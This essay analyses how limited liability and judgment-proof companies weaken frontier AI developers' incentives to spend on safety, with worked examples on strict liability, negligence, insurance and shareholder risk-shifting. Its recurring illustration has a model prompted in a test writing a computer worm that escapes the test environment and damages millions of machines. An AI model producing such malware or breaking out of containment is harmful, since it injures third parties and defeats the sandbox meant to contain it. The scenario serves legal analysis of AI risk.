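# Limited liability and unequal payoffs in frontier AI: who gains from the risks and who bears the losses

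## What does limited liability protect, and whom?

Limited liability is the rule that a company's shareholders can lose the money they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Nearly all large businesses have it, including frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a company can pay for the harm it causes, the rule makes little difference to the people harmed. If the harm exceeds what the company can pay, someone other than its owners bears most of the remaining loss.

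Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, mostly computing equipment and cash. It owes a bank $2 billion, secured by the equipment, and owes its suppliers another $1 billion, which leaves $7 billion for the shareholders. It has no liability insurance. During a test, researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The figures are invented, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) uses this accident to show how a developer might end up in court. Suppose the damage comes to $100 billion, ten times the company's assets.

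The owners of the ruined machines never dealt with the company, so they have no contract to sue on. They can instead seek damages, money to cover their losses, under tort law, which deals with wrongful injuries and doesn't require a contract. Under the ordinary standard, negligence, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by running the test in an environment it had never properly checked. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay however careful it had been. American courts apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to add new ones. Suppose the victims win anyway, and the court awards them the full $100 billion.

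The company now owes $103 billion and owns $10 billion, so it is insolvent. Under American bankruptcy law, the bank collects first, from the equipment that secures its loan. The tort victims and the ordinary unsecured creditors share the remaining $8 billion in proportion to their claims. Those claims total $101 billion, so they receive just under eight cents on the dollar.

| | Claim or stake | Receives | Loses |
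|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing |
| Suppliers | $1 billion | $0.08 billion | $0.92 billion |
| Victims | $100 billion | $7.92 billion | $92.08 billion |
| Shareholders | $7 billion | nothing | $7 billion |

The losses add up to the $100 billion of harm, and the owners bear seven of it. The $92 billion left with the victims is the uncovered loss, the part of a harm that exceeds the company's ability to pay. Some victims will have insurance of their own, and a government may step in to help, but neither takes anything further from the shareholders. An investor who also owns a house and stakes in forty other companies keeps all of them. (The stock market may have valued the developer at many times $10 billion the week before, on the strength of profits still to come, but victims can collect only from what survives the disaster.)

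Something similar happened to the American asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, a 1991 paper by the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, reports that the company's bankruptcy reorganisation put $1.7 billion, most of the firm's value, into a trust for asbestos victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion.

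Bankruptcy statistics also undercount how often companies do more harm than they can pay for. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a company with net assets of $3 billion that causes $10 billion in damage. Its victims may well settle for $2.5 billion, because they could collect at most $3 billion and a trial would be slow and might go against them. The company would then stay in business, and the other $7.5 billion in losses would not appear in the statistics.

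### Two limits

The developer in the example owes the full $103 billion, so the common statement that a company "has limited liability" is a little misleading. The victims cannot collect the full amount because the company, like anyone else, cannot pay more than it has, and the law does not require shareholders to make up the shortfall. Economists and lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. A person can be judgment-proof without ever forming a company, as in the case of an uninsured driver with an empty bank account.

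Repealing the legal rule would leave the practical limit in place. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), whose *Limited Liability and the Corporation* is the best-known defence of the rule, point out that anyone whose assets fall short of their expected liabilities is tempted to take too much risk. Hansmann and Kraakman, who criticise the rule, agree that unlimited liability would only move the limit to the point where the shareholders themselves go bankrupt. How much more the victims would recover depends on the shareholders' other wealth. If the owners of the example company had another $30 billion between them, and the law let the victims reach it, the victims would recover about $38 billion instead of $8 billion. If the owners were two founders with no wealth besides their shares, the victims would recover nothing extra. In both cases the victims would still bear most of the loss.

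Limited liability protects owners most when they are far richer than the company, as when a wealthy parent owns a thinly funded subsidiary. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) describes parents that take profits out of a dangerous subsidiary as dividends and abandon it if the danger materialises. No generally applicable American law requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or to buy liability insurance, and LoPucki concludes that owners in effect choose how much money an injured person can collect.

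Lenders, suppliers, managers and other employees have this protection too, not just shareholders. In Easterbrook and Fischel's illustration, a person who pays $100 for a share risks only $100, as does a person who buys a $100 bond or sells the company $100 of goods on credit. Managers and other employees are not liable for the company's acts merely because they work there, though they can be liable for their own. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, stockholders are not liable for the corporation's debts unless its charter or their own conduct makes them so. That law governs at least one leading developer, Anthropic, which gives Delaware as its state of incorporation in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing it made before selling shares to the public.

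The Delaware provision refers to "debts" and does not mention torts. The state's statute for limited liability companies, *Del. Code tit. 6, § 18-303* (2026), expressly covers liabilities in both tort and contract. Hansmann and Kraakman thought the vaguer wording in corporation statutes was appropriate because they believed tort law should determine who pays for an injury. In practice, limited liability has extended to corporate torts for more than a century.

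The people and institutions behind frontier developers include founders and staff, venture and sovereign wealth funds, cloud and chip companies, public shareholders and, for a developer such as Google DeepMind, a parent company. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, while seven co-founders kept control through a single special share, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

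### Lenders and strangers

The suppliers in the example also lost 92 cents on the dollar. Their loss is less troubling than the victims', because the suppliers chose to extend credit and could set their terms.

A lender considering a one-year loan to the developer without security can compare it with a safe government bond. If the bond pays 4% and the lender thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer will collapse and repay nothing, the lender has to charge about 9.5% to do as well on average, since 1.04 divided by 0.95 is roughly 1.095. The company therefore pays for the risk of its own collapse even if it never collapses. If it can persuade the lender that the chance is 1%, the rate drops to about 5%, so it has a reason to become safer and to prove it. Lenders can also ask for conditions, such as security over equipment, limits on what the company pays out to shareholders, or a personal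 guarantee from the owners.

Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that limited liability imposes no uncompensated cost on creditors who deal with a company voluntarily and know the risks. They argue that not every such creditor needs to be an expert, because a union or a bondholders' trustee can understand a danger that individual members miss and obtain terms that protect the whole group. Where no creditor can judge the risk, lenders will tend to assume the worst and charge accordingly.

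None of this helps the owner of a machine that the worm destroyed. That owner is a tort creditor, someone with a claim for an injury who never agreed to deal with the company and never set a price for the risk. Most of the victims had probably never heard of the developer. They had no contract with it, so they could not have inspected its accounts or offered a lower rate in exchange for better containment. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that limited liability in tort lets owners decide on their own how much of their property can be used to pay for the injuries their company causes.

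A prudent lender can even make things worse for the victims. Suppose the developer had borrowed $8 billion from the bank instead of $2 billion and raised correspondingly less from shareholders, who now have $1 billion at stake. It owns the same equipment and runs the same test. After the worm escapes, the bank takes its $8 billion, and the victims and suppliers divide the remaining $2 billion, about two cents on the dollar. For this reason, Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability, combined with the order of payment in bankruptcy, biases companies towards borrowing.

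The line between the two groups of creditors is not always clear. A hospital whose network goes down because of the worm has no relationship with the developer. A business that licensed the developer's model and lost its own files has a contract, but may not have understood what could go wrong. Easterbrook and Fischel count consumers and employees as voluntary creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman would treat victims as tort creditors despite a contract if people in their position could not have assessed the risk beforehand and declined to deal.

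### The case for the rule

The economic defence of limited liability starts from the large company with many small investors. If each investor were liable for all the company's debts, a person with $1,000 in shares would be risking their home and savings on the decisions of managers they had never met. They would have to watch both the managers and the other shareholders closely. The other shareholders would matter because creditors pursue whoever has money, so when a rich shareholder sells to a poor one, everyone else's exposure rises. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that a cap on losses saves most of this effort and makes it irrelevant who the other shareholders are.

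The cap also makes shares easy to trade. Without it, a share would be worth less to wealthy investors, who would have more to lose, so there could be no single market price. The cap allows a single price, which can reflect what traders know about the company. It also lets an investor who thinks the managers are doing badly buy enough shares to replace them.

Limited liability also lets investors diversify, reducing their risk by spreading money across many companies. Without it, the failure of any one company could cost them everything they owned, so each new holding would add to their risk of ruin. They would hold few shares and demand a higher return on them. Managers would turn down uncertain but worthwhile projects, including the development of new products. This is a serious argument for limited liability in an industry that needs as much capital as AI does, but it concerns individuals.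 Easterbrook and Fischel accept that letting creditors reach a parent company's assets exposes no person to unlimited liability and preserves the benefits of diversification and trading. They were discussing subsidiaries and did not think parents should always pay, but their concession is relevant to AI because so many of the large shareholders are themselves companies.

Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contracts, where it lets owners and lenders divide the risk as they see fit, but not for torts. They argue that the worries about trading and diversification mostly assume a court could make any one shareholder pay the entire bill, and largely disappear if each shareholder owes only a part proportional to their holding. Some small companies would still close, because they could not buy enough insurance and their owners would not put personal assets at risk. Hansmann and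 Kraakman do not see this as a drawback, because a company that stays open only by leaving its victims unpaid is subsidized by them. They do not claim that unlimited liability would certainly be better, because that depends on facts that were hard to establish from the evidence they had, but they put the burden of proof on defenders of limited liability.

LoPucki is less cautious, and calls applying limited liability to torts one of mankind's "dumbest mistakes". LoPucki argues that American states adopted the rule to attract or keep businesses, before the great expansion of tort liability in the 1960s and 1970s. But LoPucki finds Easterbrook and Fischel persuasive about diversification if the alternative is a rule that makes every shareholder liable for the whole debt. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which alternative to compare limited liability with.

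Easterbrook and Fischel argue that insurance can protect injured strangers. Managers cannot spread their careers over many companies as shareholders spread their money, so they have a reason to insure the company against ruinous claims, sometimes for more than its capital. The insurer then charges for risk much as a lender would. This seems right for their example, a company with a fleet of trucks, but it is much less convincing for a computer worm that hits millions of machines at once. They acknowledge that insurers may refuse highly correlated risks and will exclude very large losses, and that a company facing enormous claims may prefer to pay its managers extra for the danger and hold less capital. An insurance executive told Hansmann and Kraakman that the most liability cover any corporation could buy in 1990 outside specialist markets was between $400 million and $500 million.

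## How does a limit on losses change what a company spends on safety?

A company deciding how much to spend on safety compares the spending with the damages it expects to avoid. It can never pay more in damages than it has, so losses beyond its assets don't affect the decision. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with assets of $30,000, who treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. Shavell used this observation to model how much care such a person, or a company in the same position, would take.

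### Shavell's model

Let x be what a company spends on care, which covers any precaution that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as testing, safeguards or delay. Let p(x) be the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, and let h be the harm if one happens. Each extra dollar of care lowers the chance, though by less than the dollar before it. Society bears both the cost of the care and the expected harm, so it does best when the company chooses x to minimise

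x + p(x)h.

Spending another dollar on care is worthwhile as long as it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. Shavell calls the point where the last dollar reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar the efficient level of care. At that point −p′(x)h = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of disaster per extra dollar of care and h is the harm a disaster would cause.

Now suppose that the company is strictly liable and has assets of A. It can lose no more than A, so it minimises

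x + p(x)·min(A, h),

where min(A, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If the company can pay in full, this is the same sum as society's, and it chooses the efficient level of care. If A is less than h, it stops where −p′(x)A = 1, which is too early. At the efficient level, the last dollar of care saves society a dollar of expected harm but saves the company only A/h of a dollar. For a company with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm, that is two and a half cents. When assets are low enough, even the first dollar of care saves the company less than a dollar, and Shavell shows that it then takes no care at all.

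How much a company underspends on safety depends on how much that spending reduces the chance of disaster. Suppose every additional $20 million halves the chance. The company with $5 billion in assets would keep spending until the chance was about 0.6%. If it had to pay for the full $200 billion in harm, it would keep spending until the chance was about 0.014%. The limit on its losses cuts its safety spending by only a little over $100 million, but makes disaster about forty times more likely, which matches the ratio of harm to assets.

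Shavell keeps h fixed and lets care change only the chance of an accident, but some precautions reduce the size of the harm. For example, a developer might build a way to stop an escaped worm after it has infected a million machines rather than a hundred million. If that cuts the damage from $200 billion to $50 billion, a company with $5 billion loses $5 billion either way, so the precaution saves it nothing. Weil makes this point in *Your AI Breaks It?*, arguing that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care about further increases in the harm. The cap on losses therefore weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster, and it removes the incentive to make a disaster smaller unless the damage would fall below what the company has.

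### Three safety regimes

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives an example that illustrates the model. A developer has assets of $5 billion and faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can buy a basic safety regime for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also co-wrote the paper with the worm example, provides these figures and the chance of disaster under each regime. The totals are calculated from them, and the last column assumes strict liability.

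| Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $4,000 million | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2,000 million | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,000 million | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million | $205 million |

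Society does best with the most expensive safety regime, which costs $200 million, while the company does best with the cheapest, which costs $10 million. Moving from the cheapest to the most expensive would cost an extra $190 million and cut expected harm by $1.8 billion. The company would gain only $45 million from that reduction, so it doesn't pay for the upgrade.

A richer company would spend more on safety. The $50 million regime costs $40 million more than the basic one and lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. It is worth buying if half a percent of the company's assets exceeds $40 million, which means assets above $8 billion. The comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and lowers the chance by a further 0.4 points, so the company buys it if its assets exceed $37.5 billion.

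A company with $40 billion would therefore choose what is best for society, even though a disaster would leave $160 billion of harm unpaid. This is partly because the example has only three regimes. If the company could adjust its safety spending a dollar at a time, as in Shavell's model, it would spend at least slightly too little unless it could pay for all the harm. Still, the example shows that a company can have enough at stake to choose well and far too little to compensate its victims.

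The model also uses one number, A, both for what victims could collect and for what the owners could lose. In practice these can be far apart. Suppose a developer has $5 billion of equipment and cash, but the stock market values it at $50 billion because investors expect large profits. If a disaster would destroy the whole business, the owners have $50 billion to lose, and on Ramakrishnan's figures they would want the $200 million regime. The victims would still collect at most $5 billion. (All of this assumes that the owners care only about their average return. Shareholders who keep the gains and escape most of the losses may actually prefer more risk.)

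### Activity levels and insurance

A company chooses how much of a risky activity to do, called its activity level, as well as how careful to be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates the difference with driving, where the activity level is the number of miles driven and care is how cautiously the driver covers each mile. A developer's activity level includes how many powerful models it trains and whether it releases them.

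Suppose the $5 billion developer expects a model to earn $100 million before any spending on safety or damages. Even with the comprehensive regime, the model would cost society $400 million in care and expected harm. The developer still releases it, because with the basic regime the model costs the developer only $60 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, just because it has so little to lose. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) likewise concludes that companies with too little wealth are unlikely to choose the right scale of operation.

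Making the company take more care would not fully solve this. If a regulator required the $200 million regime, the developer's cost would rise to $205 million, and it would still release models that earned $250 million. Shavell notes that a weakness of safety regulation is that companies have to follow the rules but don't have to pay for the harm that remains.

These comparisons count only the developer's earnings as a benefit. If a model that earns $100 million also brings $500 million in benefits to people who never pay for it, releasing it may be the right decision. Ramakrishnan puts a lot of weight on such benefits and worries that making developers pay for all the harm would discourage useful releases. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments can reward those benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. This seems better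 targeted than leaving damages unpaid, because the amount a developer avoids paying depends on how much harm it could do and how little it owns, not on how useful its models are.

Insurance could in principle correct the activity level. A fully insured company would pay a premium equal to the expected harm, so it would release only models worth that premium. But the companies that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. In Ramakrishnan's example, a fair premium for the full $200 billion would be $2 billion under the basic regime, while the company's expected loss without insurance is $50 million. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about average outcomes never buys cover for harm beyond its assets, and one that dislikes risk buys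 it only if its assets are large enough. Easterbrook and Fischel may be right that managers want insurance to protect their careers, but in Ramakrishnan's example they would have to persuade the owners to pay forty times the company's expected loss without insurance. Weil proposes making insurance compulsory, and repeats the proposal in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026).

### Would negligence work better?

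Shavell argues that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A company that takes enough care doesn't have to pay at all under negligence, while under strict liability more care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay.

Shavell assumes that courts know the efficient level of care and require exactly that. A company then compares the cost of meeting the standard with the cost of ignoring it, which includes the chance of losing everything. If its assets are very small, it ignores the standard and behaves just as it would under strict liability. If its assets are above a critical level, it takes efficient care. That level is lower than the harm, so some companies that cannot pay in full still take efficient care.

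Ramakrishnan applies this argument to disasters that would bankrupt even the richest developers. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model cautiously, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or less cautiously, for considerably more profit, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to be cautious, because either release carries the same 1% chance of losing everything it owns. Under negligence, the cautious release might persuade a jury that the developer acted reasonably, and it would then keep its assets. Ramakrishnan argues that with so much at stake, even a modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability is a significant incentive to be cautious.

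Suppose the developer has $500 billion, and caution improves its chance of winning the case by 20 percentage points. Caution is then worth 20% of 1% of $500 billion, or $1 billion, to the developer. It will give up to $1 billion in profit to be cautious, whereas under strict liability it would give up nothing. But the cautious release reduces expected harm by $40 billion, and caution would be worth only $5 billion to the developer even if it guaranteed winning the case.

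Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability may shift influence within a company from lawyers and compliance staff to people who are less sensitive to the risks. Under negligence, the general counsel can tell the company's leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection against ruin, but under strict liability that argument isn't available.

The example with three regimes is less favourable to negligence liability than Ramakrishnan suggests. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the $5 billion company a significant incentive to adopt the $50 million and $200 million regimes, depending on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. If the court requires the $50 million regime, the company will comply, because ignoring the standard would cost it $60 million. But if the court requires the $200 million regime, the company will ignore the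 standard and buy the $10 million regime, so the stricter standard leads to less safety.

The table gives the company's spending under each rule at different levels of assets, assuming that courts apply the standard without error.

| Company's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, court requires $50 million regime | Negligence, court requires $200 million regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $10 million |
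| $20 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $35 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $200 million |

If a court knew the right standard, companies would never take worse care than under strict liability, and those with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion would take better care. If the court required only the $50 million regime, a poor company would behave better, but a rich company would have no reason to do more than the court required. Under strict liability, the company with $100 billion would have bought the best regime without a court having to identify it.

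### Can a court ask whether to release a model at all?

Weil, who favours strict liability, objects that negligence rules have little effect on whether, or how much, people engage in a risky activity. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that if a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety practices, not whether they should have built the system at all. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil also argues that if a model does harm through behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, there is no reasonable precaution that a court could say the developer should have taken.

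Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself count as a failure of care, and courts have sometimes found that the careful choice was not to act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if a club cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also looked for but did not find a case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behaviour. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

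Ramakrishnan is probably right that a developer could not escape liability just by calling a reckless release an "activity". But a court would find it much harder to judge a model that helps millions of people and carries a 0.1% chance of disaster than a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence or defer to other branches of government.

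Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care also doesn't pay for the harm its release may still cause. Suppose the court requires the $200 million safety regime, the company buys it, and the court agrees that the release was reasonable. The remaining 0.1% chance of disaster still means $200 million of expected harm, and the company pays for none of it. Under strict liability, a company that could pay in full would have to count that expected harm when deciding whether to release the model. This is the strongest point on Weil's side, but it weakens as the company's assets shrink relative to the harm. With assets of $40 billion, strict liability would add only $40 million to the expected cost of release, a fifth of the expected harm. With $5 billion, it would add only $5 million, even if the company bought the same regime.

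Weil's argument about research has the same difficulty. Courts can require only precautions that exist, so a negligence rule gives developers little reason to invent new ones, while strict liability rewards any discovery that makes harm less likely. Suppose nobody has yet invented the $200 million regime, and the company has to decide whether to look for it. The regime would lower the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. Before the cost of using it, that reduction is worth $800 million to society but $20 million to a strictly liable company with $5 billion. Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter disasters that would bankrupt the company, and would add punitive damages after near misses, meaning harmful events small enough for the company to pay for.

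### What courts would have to judge

The case for negligence depends on courts being able to recognise good care. Weil considers strict liability easier to apply, because a court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can look at a company's policies, release decisions and overall accident record without understanding how a model works internally, much as they judge human error without understanding the brain.

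Even so, some uncertainty will remain, and it reduces the incentive. Suppose that, for the company with $5 billion, the basic regime would certainly count as negligent while the $50 million regime might not. The basic regime costs the company $60 million in all. The $50 million regime costs $50 million plus a 0.5% chance of a trial that could take all its assets. The company will choose the $50 million regime only if its lawyers think the defence has at least a 60% chance of success, so even odds would not be enough.

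Courts also rely heavily on evidence that the company produces. A developer that tests its model thoroughly can use the results to show that it was careful. But, as Ramakrishnan points out, the same results can help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. A company may therefore prefer not to learn about the danger. This problem arises under both negligence and strict liability, but Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes it worse in some cases. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attackers used. If the developer offers access only through its own servers, it may have logs of how the model was used. Under either rule, the developer has a reason to publish, because the harm is then harder to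 trace. Under negligence, however, it also has to consider that a court might find publication careless.

Victims, however, may be unable to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would help them by letting a jury infer negligence when a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, or by making the developer prove that it was careful. The developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care, which would preserve some of its incentive to be careful. This compromise is sensible, but it gives up part of the advantage of negligence for the largest disasters. If juries rarely accept the defence, the developer will again lose everything however careful it was.

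### When care uses up the money at risk

Shavell treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the money available to victims. But much of a developer's care costs money that could otherwise go to victims. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that in this case a strictly liable company that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, set out the reason in a simpler version of Beard's model. A company that spends x on care has only A − x left to lose, so when it cannot pay in full it minimises

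x + p(x)(A − x).

The company stops adding to its spending on care where −p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x). The right-hand side is the expected cost to the company of another dollar of care. Spending that dollar leaves the company poorer only if no disaster happens. In a disaster, the dollar would have gone to the victims anyway, so they in effect pay part of the cost of the care.

This subsidy equals p, the chance of disaster. If a company has a 40% chance of causing a ruinous accident, a dollar of care costs it only 60 cents, and it may well spend more than the efficient amount. At a 1% chance the dollar costs 99 cents, and at 0.1% it costs 99.9 cents. In Ramakrishnan's example, the subsidy lowers the cost of the basic regime from $60 million to $59.9 million, and the company moves to the $50 million regime at assets of $7.97 billion instead of $8 billion. Overspending is even less of a concern.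 If care could vary continuously, and the efficient level left a 0.1% chance of $200 billion in harm, a company would overspend only if it was less than $200 million short of being able to pay in full.

The subsidy also complicates the comparison between the two liability rules. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's result. Miceli and Segerson find instead that negligence still produces efficient care over a wider range of assets, provided the court sets the standard at the efficient level. Ramakrishnan's figures fit their conclusion. If the company pays for care out of its assets, it needs about $30.05 billion before it adopts the $200 million regime under a negligence rule that requires it, and about $37.5 billion before it does so under strict liability.

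## Why might investors prefer the riskier plan?

Shavell's model concerns how much a company spends on making an activity safer. A company also has to choose between plans, such as releasing a model now or testing it for another six months. Its shareholders may prefer the more dangerous plan even if it is worse on average for everyone taken together. This is because their own losses are limited. If V is the company's value, D its debts and H the damages it owes, the shareholders receive

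max(V − D − H, 0),

which means the remainder or zero, whichever is larger. In the example of the escaped worm, H was $100 billion and the shareholders got nothing, but they would also have got nothing if H had been $7 billion or $7 trillion.

### Shares as an option

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Suppose someone has an option to buy a house for $500,000 next year. If the house is then worth $600,000, the option is worth $100,000. If the house is worth less than $500,000, however much less, the holder doesn't buy it and the option is worth nothing. The option is therefore worth more when the house's future value is more uncertain. If the house is equally likely to end up at $600,000 or $400,000, the option pays $50,000 on average. If the two possible values are $700,000 and $300,000, it pays $100,000 on average, although the average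 value of the house is the same.

Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, applied the mathematics of options to companies that borrow. When the debt falls due, the shareholders can repay it and keep the company, or walk away and leave the company to the lenders. In effect, they hold a call option, the right to buy the whole company for the amount of the debt. Merton later told Mitchell (2004), in *Model Mind*, that anyone who buys risky debt is both lending money and guaranteeing that the company's assets will be enough to repay it. The extra interest is the lender's fee for that guarantee.

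Once a company has borrowed, its owners can sometimes gain by making it riskier, because the lenders bear more of the losses and get no share of the extra profits. Economists call this risk-shifting. *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) compares it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a very small stake of their own.

Suppose a struggling AI company has $100 million and owes its lenders $100 million. If it repays them, its shareholders will get nothing. It could instead spend the money on a training run that is equally likely to leave the company worth $150 million or $30 million. This is a bad bet, since the company would be worth only $90 million on average. But the shareholders would get $50 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $25 million. The lenders would get $100 million or $30 million, an average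 of $65 million. Of the $35 million the lenders would lose on average, $25 million would go to the shareholders and the other $10 million is the company's expected loss on the bet.

If the same company had $300 million, its shareholders would turn the bet down. They would have $200 million without it and an average of $190 million with it, because they would bear the losses. Shareholders are therefore most tempted to gamble when their company is close to failure.

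Lenders know this, and Jensen and Meckling argue that lenders don't lose on average if they foresee what the owners will do. Ignoring interest, a lender who expects the gamble will pay only $65 million for a promise of $100 million. The owners then have that $65 million plus shares worth $25 million, for a total of $90 million. They could have had $100 million by convincing the lender that they wouldn't gamble. The owners bear the $10 million loss, so they have a reason to accept conditions on the loan or pay an independent auditor to check their accounts. But Jensen and Meckling point out that a contract that fully protected lenders would have to cover most of how the company operates, including how risky its projects are.

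### When a stranger bears the loss

People who might be injured by an AI system bear the risk that the developer cannot pay what it owes them. Unlike lenders, they receive no fee for taking this risk, so the owners keep what they gain by shifting risk to them and have no financial reason to promise not to.

A company can also impose much larger losses on strangers than on lenders. Lenders can lose only what they lent, so gambling at their expense is profitable only if the company has heavy debts. But the harm to strangers can be many times what the company is worth, so even a rich company with no debts can profit by putting them at risk.

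Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion and has no debts. A cautious release of its next model would add $50 billion to its value, with no risk. A fast release would add $80 billion, but with a 1% chance of causing $10,000 billion in harm. Assume, generously to the victims, that the company is liable for all the harm and that its full value can go to them.

| | Cautious release | Fast release, no disaster (99%) | Fast release, disaster (1%) | Fast release, average |
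|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $1,050 billion | $1,080 billion | nothing | $1,069.2 billion |
| Victims' uncovered loss | nothing | nothing | $8,920 billion | $89.2 billion |
| Society as a whole | $1,050 billion | $1,080 billion | −$8,920 billion | $980 billion |

The shareholders expect to gain $19.2 billion by choosing speed, while society expects to lose $70 billion. The $89.2 billion difference is the average uncovered loss. It corresponds to the lenders' loss in the earlier example.

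Even these shareholders would choose caution if the chance of disaster were 3%, because the risk of losing a very valuable business would outweigh the extra $30 billion. They prefer speed only while the risk is below about 2.8%, which is $30 billion divided by the $1,080 billion they could lose. For society, the limit is $30 billion divided by $10,000 billion, or 0.3%. The owners would therefore accept a risk between 0.3% and 2.8% even though it is too high for the public.

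The range is wider for a company that is worth less. If the developer were worth $100 billion before the release, its shareholders would prefer speed at any risk below about 16.7%. If its existing business were worth nothing, they would accept a risk of up to 37.5%. Debt has a similar effect, because the shareholders of a company that is worth $1,000 billion but owes $900 billion have only $100 billion to lose.

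Lenders to this indebted company would also lose most of their money in a disaster, but a well-informed lender would charge more interest and allow the fast release rather than protect the public by insisting on caution. Lenders would lose only about $8 billion on average from the fast release, even if they had no security and had to share what was left with the victims. Shareholders would gain about $28 billion on average, so they could pay the lenders enough extra interest to cover the risk and still profit.

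### Which investors does this describe?

The option account describes an investor who gains from a company's successes, can lose only a limited amount from its failures and isn't otherwise affected by the company. Some of the people and institutions behind frontier developers fit this description much better than others.

A venture fund in a young startup is probably the clearest example of an investor who might prefer the riskier plan. It raises money from large institutions and spreads it over many companies, and most of its profit comes from one or two that return at least ten times the investment. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) reports that the most successful funds have a higher share of failures than others, but also a few enormous wins. *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that missing one of those wins usually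 matters more to a fund than another failed company. The fund's managers also take a share of its profits only if it returns more than the institutions put in, so their pay resembles an option.

Founders tend to be more cautious than investors because their savings and careers are tied up in one company. Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors overcome this caution with an unspoken bargain. The founders pursue a high-risk strategy, and in return the investors let them sell some shares early, keep them in their jobs when the company struggles and ease their exit if it fails. The terms of the investors' shares also encourage founders to take risks. Suppose investors put in $100 million and have the right to get it back first. If the company sells for $100 million, the founders get nothing, but if it sells for $1 billion, they get a large part of it, so their shares also pay off like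 an option. Broughman and Wansley conclude that society bears risks under this bargain without being paid for them.

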